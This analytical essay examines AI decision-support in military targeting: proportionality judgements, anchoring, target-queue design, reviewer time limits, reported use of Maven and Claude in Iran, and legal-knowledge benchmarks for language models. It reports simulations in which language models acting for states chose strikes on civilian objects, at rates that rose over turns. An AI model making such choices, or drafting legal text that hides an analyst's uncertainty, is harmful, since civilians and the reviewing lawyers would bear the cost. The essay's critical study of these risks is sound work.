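Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, in *Unreliable protection* (2020), tested how reliably people apply the proportionality principle. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where some of the researchers worked, the team surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the US public. The researchers gave participants two scenarios and examined whether people within a group gave similar answers, whether the answers changed when relevant facts changed, and whether biases affected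 them.

Experts and officers did well on relevant facts, unlike the public, so their training seems to help. Expected deaths also affect decisions in experiments where people approve or reject simulated strikes. But the experts did not come close to agreeing on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, describes "wide disagreement" and concludes that it casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. Israeli officers were less tolerant of high civilian casualties than American ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDI study reveals*, so nationality may also play a part.

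An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their judgements responded to the facts that ought to matter, but also correlated with their ideological preferences. Those preferences were not randomly assigned, so the correlation does not establish that they influenced the judgements.

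These findings complicate Dorsey and Woodcock's argument. If the judgement they want to protect varies this much between experts, the lives of the people in the hall may depend on who is on duty. The law accepts that reasonable commanders can differ in close cases, but wide disagreement among specialists who read the same scenario is harder to defend.

The experts disagreed about how many deaths would be too many, and a more accurate death estimate would not resolve that disagreement. Their answers therefore give less support to casualty software than its defenders might hope. Two commanders who both accept an estimate of four deaths can still reach opposite decisions. A fixed cut-off would make them act alike, but it would ignore the purpose of each strike, so it is safer to use a cut-off as a trigger for referral than as a limit.

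The stronger case for recording casualty estimates is that they can be reviewed later. Comparing estimates with the results of many strikes shows whether the method is reliable. This works best when the forecast gives the probability of each outcome. Suppose it gives a strike on a hall a one in ten chance of killing thirty people. If the strike does kill thirty, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. But if that happens in 30 out of 100 such strikes, the analysts have been too optimistic and a commander should stop trusting them. A forecast of "low risk" cannot be tested this way because it does not state a probability. The review also depends on the armed forces finding out how many people died. If they undercount the deaths, estimates that were too optimistic will look more accurate than they were.

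Intuition also has weaknesses when the numbers are large. Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen argue that gut feeling can cut short deliberation about proportionality. Their case, which Quist summarises in *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, includes psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each person as the number of victims rises. In a 1997 study of a related effect by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, participants thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 people than to save the same number in a camp of 250,000. A targeting screen that gives expected deaths as a share of the district's population could likewise make them seem less important, since thirty deaths in a district of 100,000 would appear as 0.03 per cent.

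Slovic and Cohen also mention the prominence effect, in which people choosing between two things they value tend to favour the one that is easier to justify. For a commander, this will often be the security of her own side. She may sincerely value civilian lives and still approve almost every strike. If she has to write down an estimate, she must at least state the civilian harm she is accepting.

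None of these studies of proportionality used a targeting interface. Participants judged written cases without a map, a ranked list or a time limit, and no study showed them a machine's estimate and measured how far their judgements departed from it. Dorsey presents anchoring on casualty estimates as a risk but does not claim that anyone has measured it in commanders.

The closest evidence comes from criminal courts, where professionals also have to turn an open-ended standard into a number. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a 9 gave almost eight, although they knew the number was irrelevant to the case. Because a casualty estimate is relevant to a proportionality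 judgement, it should influence that judgement, which makes it hard to tell when it has too much influence.

If commanders are anchored in the same way, the effect on civilians will depend on which number they see first. An expected 12 deaths could seem acceptable after a cut-off of 20, whereas a cut-off of zero could make even one death seem to need an explanation. A screen that first showed the 30 people who might be in the hall would make the commander more cautious.

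## Target queues, time limits and precautions

In a large campaign, the tyre workshop would be one entry in a queue. Staff would see the entries in a certain order, with some choices already filled in and limited time for each. These conditions affect two duties that come before the proportionality judgement: verifying the target and choosing the way of attacking that harms civilians least.

### Order, defaults and volume

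Suppose the army has found forty places where the armed group keeps roughly equal numbers of rockets. The software ranks them by how soon an aircraft can reach each one. The workshop comes third because aircraft are already circling near the town, and a barn in an empty field comes thirty-first. The commander has enough aircraft for ten strikes tonight. Her screen shows ten entries, and she approves them all.

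Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I would have favoured the barn, which offers a similar advantage and endangers nobody nearby, but the commander never compared it with the workshop. If the software had sorted the list by expected civilian deaths, lowest first, the barn would have come near the top. However, that order could push the group's most dangerous launcher to the bottom. Article 57(3) matters less as an army's capacity grows, because a force that can hit all forty places in one night may see no need to choose between them.

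A default is the option that takes effect unless somebody changes it. If the workshop's file opens with a large bomb already selected, a weapons specialist has to do extra work to propose a smaller one. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82 per cent stayed in. Specialists choosing a bomb probably think harder than people filling in a web form, so the effect may be weaker for them. It could also protect civilians if the software selected the smallest adequate bomb by default.

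An interface can also make approval the default by requiring five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap*. Reviewers may also worry more about rejecting a target than about approving it. Klaudia Klonowska has written that fast, numerous recommendations create "a climate of risk where recommendations are not to be ignored". An officer who rejects a real rocket store may have to explain the next rocket attack, but the army may never find out that an approved target was wrong.

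Even careful reviewers find errors harder to catch when they have many targets to check. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Later work found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners. A reviewer who has seen ninety-nine correct targets may therefore be poorly prepared to notice that the hundredth is a clinic. Better software could make the remaining errors even harder to notice by making them rarer.

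### Options that never reach the commander

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the term "triage trap" for a workflow in which AI determines which options a commander gets to consider. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander gives too much weight to a recommendation she can see. For example, she might see both a workshop and a barn on her screen and pick the workshop because the software highlighted it. In the triage trap, the barn isn't on her screen, so she can't choose it even if she distrusts the software.

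His example of overweighting is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence crews trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them. This contributed to two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The crews had the contradicting evidence, so better training could have helped them use it.

To show how commanders can miss better options, Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was searching hotel camera feeds for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system moved that camera down its list and promoted better matches from elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage only because another sensor indicated that the man might have left, and then recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert offers the story as an illustration rather than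 proof, and he does not say how often commanders miss a better option this way.

The line he draws is less clear than he suggests, because automation bias also includes errors of omission, such as overlooking an unmarked clinic. A helpful test is whether the user could have seen the missing item. An operator could have spotted the clinic in her video, but a commander whose software dropped the barn from the list could not have seen it there.

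A commander who relied on an analyst's summary could at least ask what the analyst had left out and why. Software could improve on the analyst's memory by keeping all discarded candidate targets, provided it includes a way to review them.

A target queue also leaves out the option of not striking. It lists targets, such as a workshop, but usually has no entry for waiting a day. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* includes inaction among the choices that people have less time to consider when the tempo is fast. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that decision-support tools can narrow the options a commander perceives, even though she still formally makes the decision.

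The two failures need different remedies. Training in scepticism may help a commander who trusts the highlighted target too readily. To address missing options, Talbert wants doctrine to require systems to show alternative targets, competing explanations or their own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He also proposes that whoever authorises a strike give a one-sentence reason for it first. Giving a reason would make the commander think about the workshop, but she would still not know about the barn.

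It is harder to say who has broken the law if the interface never shows the operator the less harmful target. The legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which an error could expose civilians to attack. On his account, this includes the army's decisions about how to classify people and which features to use, made well before an operator sees a name. By the same reasoning, the duty to choose the less harmful target could extend to the order of the target queue. An officer who tells the developers to rank targets by speed alone would then be making a legally relevant decision, perhaps months before the strike.

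### Fourteen minutes per target

How thoroughly an army can check a large queue of targets depends partly on the number of targets, the number of reviewers and the time available. Suppose an army wants to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as US Central Command says it did on the first day in Iran. Keeping ten reviewers on duty throughout would take thirty people working eight-hour shifts.

Ten reviewers on duty around the clock have 14,400 minutes a day (10 × 24 × 60). For 1,000 targets, that allows 14.4 minutes per target if one person checks each, or 7.2 minutes per person if two check each independently. Spending an hour on each target would require 42 reviewers on duty at all times. These are averages, and reviewers can have much less time when many targets arrive together. If 500 arrive in the first four hours and must be checked in that time, a single check of each can take only 4.8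 minutes.

If 1 per cent of the 1,000 targets are still wrong after review, the army will strike ten wrong targets that day. The harm to civilians will depend on whether those targets are empty sheds or family homes.

The residual error depends on how many wrong targets enter the queue and what share of them reviewers catch, which Wolf calls the detection rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of them when spending 14.4 minutes on each candidate but only 60 per cent when spending 7.2.

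| Review | Time per check | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 14.4 minutes | 10 |
| Two checks that miss different things independently | 7.2 minutes each | 8 |
| Two checks that miss the same things | 7.2 minutes each | 20 |

Two hurried reviewers can therefore do slightly better than one unhurried reviewer but, as with two classifiers, only if their errors are independent. So it would make sense for one to check the drafted summary and the other to start from the video and the calls.

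None of this describes how the US military reviewed its targets in Iran. Many targets on the first day of a planned campaign are deliberate, so staff may have checked them over months. If the same ten reviewers had worked eight hours a day for 100 days before the war, they could have spent eight hours on each target. On the day, they would then only need to check whether anything had changed, and fourteen minutes with a recent image might be enough. Reviewers are also not interchangeable, and a lone radar in the desert needs less attention than a flat in a tower block.

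Advance preparation can also be quick. Shyam Sankar claims that one person planned some 2,000 targets in two weeks, which is about five minutes per target if that person worked twelve hours a day. Planning a strike and verifying a target are different tasks, so this does not show that anyone verified a target in five minutes. Target files also go out of date, as the reported use of old intelligence in the Minab strike suggests. The arithmetic applies best to targets that staff find and strike on the same day.

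Deliberate targeting can also be too slow. Beckett, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, concluded that the deliberate targeting cycle lagged behind the campaign against Islamic State, which he classed as a low-end conflict. A staff that cannot keep up may move more decisions to dynamic targeting, which leaves even less time for each.

### Deadlines and feasible precautions

A countdown on a targeting screen could show when the weapon will arrive, when the target is likely to leave or when the aircraft will run low on fuel. If a crew is about to fire rockets, people may die if the commander waits. If the aircraft is only running low on fuel, she can often send another, and a fixed target such as a workshop will still be there. If the screen shows only "6:00", she cannot tell whether the limit is set by the enemy's actions or by her own side's schedule.

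Who sets the deadline matters because the law requires only feasible precautions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a party that deliberately compresses the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse missed precautions. This seems right for a quota that the army set for itself. The argument is less helpful when the target is enemy artillery that moves ten minutes after firing, because the army did not choose that deadline.

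Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that a precaution is required if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. He notes that the same number of operators can process fewer targets if they spend more time on each. But the army also chooses how many operators to use. In the example with one check per target, doubling the review time to 28.8 minutes would require the army to either halve its strikes that day or put ten more reviewers on duty. An army with the aircraft and bombs for 1,000 strikes would struggle to argue that it could not provide ten more reviewers, unless it had failed to train them.

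Waiting is sometimes the best precaution. In *The 'Need' for Speed*, Bo and Dorsey (2024) recommend "tactical patience", which means delaying action to see more, understand more and develop more options. They also question the theory behind acting quickly. Armies often want to complete the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than the enemy. Critics of this model say it suits settings such as air-to-air combat but transfers badly to cities, where a quick mistake can kill a family.

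### Time pressure in experiments

Bo and Dorsey add that speed makes automation bias worse. Experiments outside the military give this some support.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to solve logic puzzles by choosing medicine for a sick alien. Some participants saw an AI recommendation with an explanation before they answered, some saw it after giving a first answer, some had no AI help and some had a mixture. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one for the total time remaining and one for each puzzle.

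In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for twenty minutes with or without time pressure. Under pressure, those who saw the recommendation first answered faster and over-relied on it more often than participants in the other conditions. The researchers did not find this pattern without time pressure. This suggests that a timer is riskier on a screen that opens with a recommendation than on one that first asks for the user's own view.

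The other experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and its results were mixed. Participants changed their behaviour when the timer first appeared and kept the new behaviour after it was gone. If targeting staff respond similarly, habits formed in the first days of a campaign could persist when there is more time. However, the participants were solving puzzles about aliens, so applying the result to targeting is a large extrapolation.

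*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment closer to professional work, in which participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), their average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Their confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. These averages do not show whether the extra reliance was on good or bad advice, and relying on a reliable adviser can be sensible when time is short.

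Other results are mixed. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which time pressure sometimes raised and sometimes lowered reliance, depending on the task and when the pressure began. They also cite a study by Rastogi and others in which more time reduced people's anchoring on the AI's recommendation. None of these experiments involved lethal decisions, so they are evidence that a timer can change reliance on AI, but weaker evidence of how much it would change reliance in targeting.

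### From reducing harm to justifying it

Bo and Dorsey's legal argument begins with the duty of constant care and does not depend on automation bias. They contrast this duty with accounts from Israeli sources in *+972*. One official said staff worked quickly, had no time to examine a target in depth and felt judged by how many targets they produced. Another source said the army sometimes shelled a wide area around a rough phone location, killing civilians, when a little more work would have produced a more accurate one.

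Suppose a military staff knows only that a rocket crew's commander is in one of four houses, and shelling all four would probably kill eight civilians. Another hour's work would identify the right house, and striking only that one would probably kill two. If the target is valuable enough, eight deaths might not be excessive. The attack could still be unlawful because a feasible precaution would have prevented six of them, and a staff that checks only whether eight deaths are acceptable would miss this.

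In their longer 2025 article, Dorsey and Bo warn that this could change how armies understand their obligations. Under pressure to produce targets quickly, staff may put less effort into reducing civilian harm and more into justifying the expected harm in advance. If enough armies did this for long enough, precautions could come to seem optional.

The legal part of the argument is strong. The claim about speed is harder to establish because commanders chose to judge people by the number of targets they produced, and could have used fast software without doing so. The evidence also comes mainly from anonymous accounts of one army, which says its analysts examine each target independently. Strike records could test the claim. If Dorsey and Bo are right, staff should change the bomb, the hour or the aim point less often as daily strikes increase.

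### More lawful targets

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) presents an argument he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany that producing targets faster could increase destruction even if staff verified every target and took every precaution. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed, a limit that decision-support systems weaken.

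Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose each strike would probably kill one civilian and is proportionate by itself. Striking every target would kill about 100 civilians a year in the first case and 18,250 in the second, perhaps without any breach, because proportionality applies to each attack separately and no rule covers their combined harm.

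An army is unlikely to have the bombs and aircraft to strike everything its software finds, but a long target list still creates pressure to keep striking. Bo and Dorsey point to action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. They quote an Israeli officer who said that if one attack was called off, he moved straight on to the next because there were another 36,000 targets.

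Proportionality could limit this more than Shereshevsky and Shany's argument suggests. The 18,000th target on a list is probably worth less than the tenth. If the anticipated advantage falls, the civilian harm the law tolerates should fall too, and many later targets should fail the proportionality test. But commanders would have to reassess the advantage for each target. With a fixed casualty cut-off, they might accept the same number of civilian deaths for a junior fighter in the sixth month as in the first week.

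Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical. Nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software or would strike as much as their staffs could handle. Air forces levelled cities in the Second World War without it. The argument is probably strongest where an army wants to strike as much as it lawfully can but is held back by the difficulty of finding targets.

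One response they propose is a stricter proportionality rule. The law could presume that a strike prepared with a decision-support system is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or it could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define. The rule could also encourage the defending side to hide more fighters among civilians, since the civilians' presence would make more strikes illegal.

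It would also be hard to decide which strikes the rule covers. If software translated one intercepted call in the workshop's file, it is unclear whether the strike would count as software-assisted. Counting it would extend the rule to nearly every modern strike, but excluding it could let armies avoid the rule by describing their systems as translation or search tools. The rule could also favour worse methods, because a strike that a tired analyst prepared by hand would face a looser test than one that software had helped to verify.

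### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of these systems argue that faster processing gives people more time to protect civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains that no-strike lists can be out of date. Phone locations, aid workers' reports, recent photographs and social media posts could fill some of the gaps, but staff can rarely review them by hand because there is too much material and the targeting cycle moves too quickly. If software found a charity's post about families sheltering next to the workshop, staff could choose a smaller bomb or strike on another night.

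Suppose an analyst spends 40 minutes gathering material for each target file and 20 minutes checking it, so she completes ten files in ten hours. If software cuts the gathering to 5 minutes, her commander's orders determine whether she still prepares ten files and spends 55 minutes checking each one, or keeps the check at 20 minutes and prepares 24 files. In the second case, no target gets any more scrutiny than before.

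There are reasons to expect many armies to choose volume. The Modern War Institute essay *Targeting at Machine Speed*, by a retired US Army targeting officer, calls time the most compelling measure of how well AI performs in targeting. It also insists that commanders must keep the final say on lethal force, but a staff that superiors judge by speed has little reason to use the saved minutes for another check. Slow work may also have had a benefit. An essay on campaign planning in War on the Rocks observes that laborious staff work used to force planners to dwell on complex issues. Similarly, an analyst who had to read forty reports to write one summary might have noticed something odd in one of them.

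The published speed figures for Maven give the time saved but do not show what the staff did with it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states need to test the model, interface, operators and command structure together at a realistic pace, and that such tests are rare. A useful test would give the same targets to two staffs, only one of which has the software, and record how often each opens the original evidence, asks for another drone pass, changes the weapon or rejects the target.

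## The military lawyer's review of machine-prepared targets

The legal adviser in the tyre-workshop case had to think of his own questions about the target because nothing in the file prompted them. If software also drafted the legal assessment, he would start from a draft that already seemed to cover the main questions.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which military lawyers reviewed target files with such a system. Claims that it would improve or worsen their reviews rest on tests of the software alone, experiments with other lawyers and judges, and reasoning.

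### What the lawyer does with a target file

Under Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, states must ensure that legal advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". The article does not require a lawyer to approve any strike or to see every target. Each state decides how many lawyers it employs and where they work, so an army that goes from 20 targets a day to 300 with the same two lawyers has not obviously broken the article. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found the same duty in customary law, which also binds states outside the Protocol.

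The United States had about 5,000 military lawyers on active duty in 2025, or 0.4 per cent of the force (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*). Many of these lawyers, usually called JAGs (for judge advocate general), draft wills, prosecute soldiers or review contracts. Those who advise on operations work under the maxim "JAGs advise; commanders decide". Baker and colleagues add that the lawyer should tell the commander which advice is about what the law requires and which is about prudence.

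For the workshop, a careful adviser would want to know:

- what shows that the group keeps rockets there, and how old that evidence is
- whether a civilian business could have produced the same evidence
- who will be in and around the building at the planned hour, and how the staff know
- what the commander expects to gain from destroying it now
- which other weapons, hours and targets the staff considered
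- what change on the ground should stop the strike

A military lawyer reviewing a target usually relies on other people's summaries, a few selected images and a casualty estimate. The lawyer can ask for the recording of a call, but only if they know it exists. The political geographer Craig Jones told Democracy Now! in March 2026 that staff at bases in the United States nominate some targets and hand them to US Central Command, which has a duty to recheck the intelligence. A lawyer at Central Command may therefore be reviewing the work of analysts they have never met.

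### Advising before a strike and during one

A lawyer who reviews a target list in advance may have hours or days, and can send a file back or attach conditions to his advice, as the adviser did for the workshop. During a strike, a lawyer in the operations centre may have only minutes. He watches the same video and listens to the same conversation as the commander, and decides whether to object.

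Software creates a different risk in each setting. In the advance review, the lawyer may rely on the drafted file instead of the evidence. During the strike, the lawyer and the commander look at the same screen, so a wrong label can mislead both of them, and the lawyer's agreement is a weaker check than it seems. Conditions attached to the earlier advice can also get lost before the strike. If the operations centre's display reduces that advice to a green tick marked "legal", nobody on duty will see that it depended on the rockets still being there.

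Jones's book *The War Lawyers*, which ISRF's *New book* (2021) introduces, draws on interviews with military lawyers and others about US air strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan and Israeli strikes in Gaza. It explains how some lawyers, whom Jones calls "kill chain lawyers", became part of the chain of command that identifies and attacks targets. In his account, their advice enables violence as well as restraining it, because a lawyer's approval can give a hesitant commander the confidence to strike.

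Karnavas, a lawyer who reviewed the book, suggests that distance from the devastation makes it easier to give the advice a client wants to hear. Another reviewer, in *The War Lawyers* (Society and Space), found the account of the US kill chain rich and persuasive but thought Jones said too little about what is left of the law after lawyers have interpreted it. Interviews are good evidence of where lawyers sit and how they see their role, but weaker evidence of how many strikes they changed. Jones also did this research before armies had language models to draft text.

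### The claim that Maven writes legal justifications

In an article on the Minab school strike, Military Times reported that Maven uses Claude to rank targets, "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike along the way". The article gives no source for the claim, but if it were true, every file from the Iran campaign would have reached the lawyer with a legal justification already written.

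The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* credits *The Washington Post* with reporting that the system suggested and ranked targets, and *The Guardian* with reporting that it uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The claim about legal evaluation seems to originate with *The Guardian*. Its sentence is about Palantir's system, not Claude in particular, and cites no official, document or demonstration.

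Evaluating legal grounds is also much vaguer than drafting a justification for each strike. It could mean only checking coordinates against the no-strike list and raising an alert. The Brennan Center fairly qualified the claim with "reportedly", but a reader who sees it in four places may think there are four separate reports, when it probably rests on one unsourced sentence.

Senior officials have described a narrower role for Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to these officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Pentagon has also said that Maven can draft summaries and courses of action, and a model that can do that could also write a paragraph on proportionality. The feature is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence that it exists and even less that Maven used it for each strike.

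Staff can get legal text from a language model without any such feature. Futurism's *Strike One* describes a user who asked a Pentagon chatbot about a hypothetical second strike on two survivors. The chatbot replied that the order would be "unambiguously illegal", and a military source got a similar answer. This anecdote concerns an easy case, but it suggests that service members already ask chatbots legal questions.

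### What a ready-made legal text could change

Suppose the software gives the adviser this draft: "The workshop is a military objective because the armed group uses it to store rockets. Expected harm to two or three civilians is not excessive in relation to the destruction of some forty rockets. A night strike reflects feasible precautions."

Each sentence in the draft may be correct, but the draft covers only three issues, and the lawyer may never think of a fourth. It doesn't address whether the group has moved the rockets, whether the hall next door is occupied, or whether the barn in the empty field would have served as well as a target. A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein shows how easily people miss what a list leaves out. They gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers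 removed several major causes from the diagram, the share for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8 per cent to 47. It rose only to 14 per cent, and experienced mechanics did little better.

The draft may also anchor the lawyer's judgement. He is likely to ask whether the draft is wrong instead of whether the strike is lawful, which leaves him having to justify an objection rather than an approval.

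Fluent prose can hide missing facts. An analyst's notes might read "storage?? two calls, no one has seen inside". A language model asked for a clean paragraph may turn this into "the group uses the workshop for storage". This removes the analyst's uncertainty, which is the most important legal information in the file because the rule on doubt depends on it. After a strike, an investigator may also mistake a thousand well-written assessments for legal reviews, even though the lawyers may have done no more than click to approve them.

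Even without machine drafts, lawyers reuse templates and old paragraphs, and a tired lawyer may forget to ask about a clinic that a model would have flagged. A draft that listed the facts it relied on, their dates and what nobody had checked could make the lawyer more careful. Much depends on whether the model identifies the right issues.

### Language models tested on the law of armed conflict

Many models score well on written tests of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent.

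The questions were easier than reviewing a target file. One describes a strike expected to kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage and asks what the main constraint is. The wrong answers are that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. Most law students would find this easy. Some questions, such as one on admirals' financial disclosures, have nothing to do with targeting. Language models drafted the questions from the source texts, and models from the same families were then tested on them, although people checked the questions.

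The scoring is also limited because Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, and every refusal as a failure. A good legal adviser who read about those 15 civilians would want to know who they were and whether the strike could wait, but a model that replied with those questions would have failed the item.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the real difficulty because the models had to notice the legal problem for themselves. The researchers gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked them to recommend what to do. Where a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of situations, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three small models of the kind that could run on a laptop in the field complied in between 31.0 and 38.5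 per cent. Compressing the weakest of them further to save memory reduced its score from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent.

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. Models that named more of the relevant constraints also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to recognise a constraint. That is the worst kind of error for a reviewing lawyer, because the draft would not mention the constraint. Even Claude Opus 4.6 missed about one applicable constraint in ten. The scenarios were full of legal problems, so the rate for routine targets could be lower.

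These scores should be treated with some caution. The three language models that marked the answers were also among the models tested. They used checklists written by military law experts, which turned proportionality into items to tick even though lawyers often disagree about how to judge it.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* ran 90 simulated crises in which three models acted for states and chose their actions turn by turn. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average expected civilian toll of the models' choices, on the study's own scale, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models acted as governments rather than as advisers, and newer models have since replaced them. But the rise matters to a lawyer who reviews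 a whole night's targets in one long conversation, because the model might become more permissive as it continues.

The three tests suggest that models are better at recognising a rule in a question than at identifying that it applies, and are least reliable when pursuing a goal over many turns. None of the tests checked whether a model would request a crucial fact missing from a target file.

### Lawyers and judges with AI advice

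Experiments with other legal professionals have had mixed results. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks with or without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview were 34 to 140 per cent more productive on most tasks, and the quality of their work often improved, but they also handed in more invented material. The students were writing for a grader, no lives were at stake, and the tasks did not include reviewing a conclusion that somebody wanted them to reach.

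Judges do not always follow an algorithm's assessment. In a Wisconsin trial reported by Kosuke Imai and colleagues in 2023, a judge received an algorithm's risk scores in a random half of 1,891 cases of people awaiting trial. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In a 2020 study by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, 340 judges sentenced an imaginary defendant. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to jail him if he was poor and less likely if he was well off, even though the assessment was the same.

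Military lawyers might behave like any of these groups. The Wisconsin result is a reason not to assume they would sign whatever the software drafted. The sentencing result suggests that advice can change decisions by supporting what people were already inclined to do, and a lawyer on a commander's staff usually knows which answer the commander wants.

### When it is reasonable to rely on an output

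Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects investigators of a mistaken strike to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. Lyngaas reports this view in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* and adds that the law sets few explicit limits on where commanders may use AI. Whether the reliance was reasonable therefore depends on the reasonable commander standard and on what such a commander would have known about the system.

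On a strict view, nobody can reasonably rely on a system without knowing how often it is wrong in conditions like the present ones. Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey come close to this view in Opinio Juris, where they want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law and note that companies' tests do not adequately cover over-reliance or anchoring. The opposing view is that commanders have always relied on informants and analysts whose error rates nobody knows, and that it would be odd to demand an error rate only from software, which may well be more accurate.

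Both views have some merit, but an army can test software on thousands of past cases before anyone depends on it, which it cannot do with an informant, so failing to test software is harder to excuse. A commander cannot run such tests herself, so it makes sense to ask less of her than of the army. She should know what the system is for, where it has failed and what it does not cover.

According to Military Times, Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that an experimental Air Force targeting AI had been right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence rating was 90 per cent. A commander who had seen only the confidence rating might have acted reasonably in relying on it, but an officer who knew the accuracy rate and did not tell her would have acted unreasonably.

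Ignoring a correct warning can also be unreasonable, if staff had good reason to heed it at the time. Suppose software marks 50 files out of 1,000 "possible school or clinic" and is right about five of them. Busy staff might learn to dismiss the warning, and would be right nine times out of ten. But if each file needs one more drone pass of 15 minutes, checking all 50 takes twelve and a half hours of flying and saves five schools or clinics. Such a check is hard to call infeasible when the targets are fixed and can wait.

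The Pentagon's own claims make it even harder to use lack of time as an excuse for not checking information about civilians. In a report to Congress that Shoker and Dorsey discuss, it said that its centre for civilian protection had built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, as well as an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in an exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it does not measure accuracy.

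If every ignored warning became evidence against commanders, some staffs would probably turn the warnings off, and commanders might raise this as an objection. Turning them off should not protect commanders much, because the standard covers information that was reasonably available as well as information on the screen.

### Who answers for a mistake

The Pentagon's position, an official told Lyngaas, is that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". US doctrine also holds the commander accountable whatever her lawyer advised. This accountability gives her a strong reason to ask questions, but it is less effective when the mistake lies in something she could not see.

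Suppose a strike hits a workshop that turns out to have held only tyres. The commander relied on the lawyer, the lawyer relied on a draft written by a model, and the model used a file in which an analyst had accepted a label. Each person can say that relying on the previous step was normal practice, but perhaps nobody checked what the workshop held. A lawyer's signature should therefore count in the commander's favour only if the lawyer reviewed the evidence behind the draft.

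Criminal law will seldom reach such a case. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and under the Statute of the International Criminal Court an honest mistake of fact can defeat the charge even if it was careless. The same reasoning protects the adviser unless he knew the attack was unlawful and assisted it. The state remains responsible for the acts of its armed forces under Article 91 of the Protocol and general international law, so victims may have a claim against it even when no individual is guilty.

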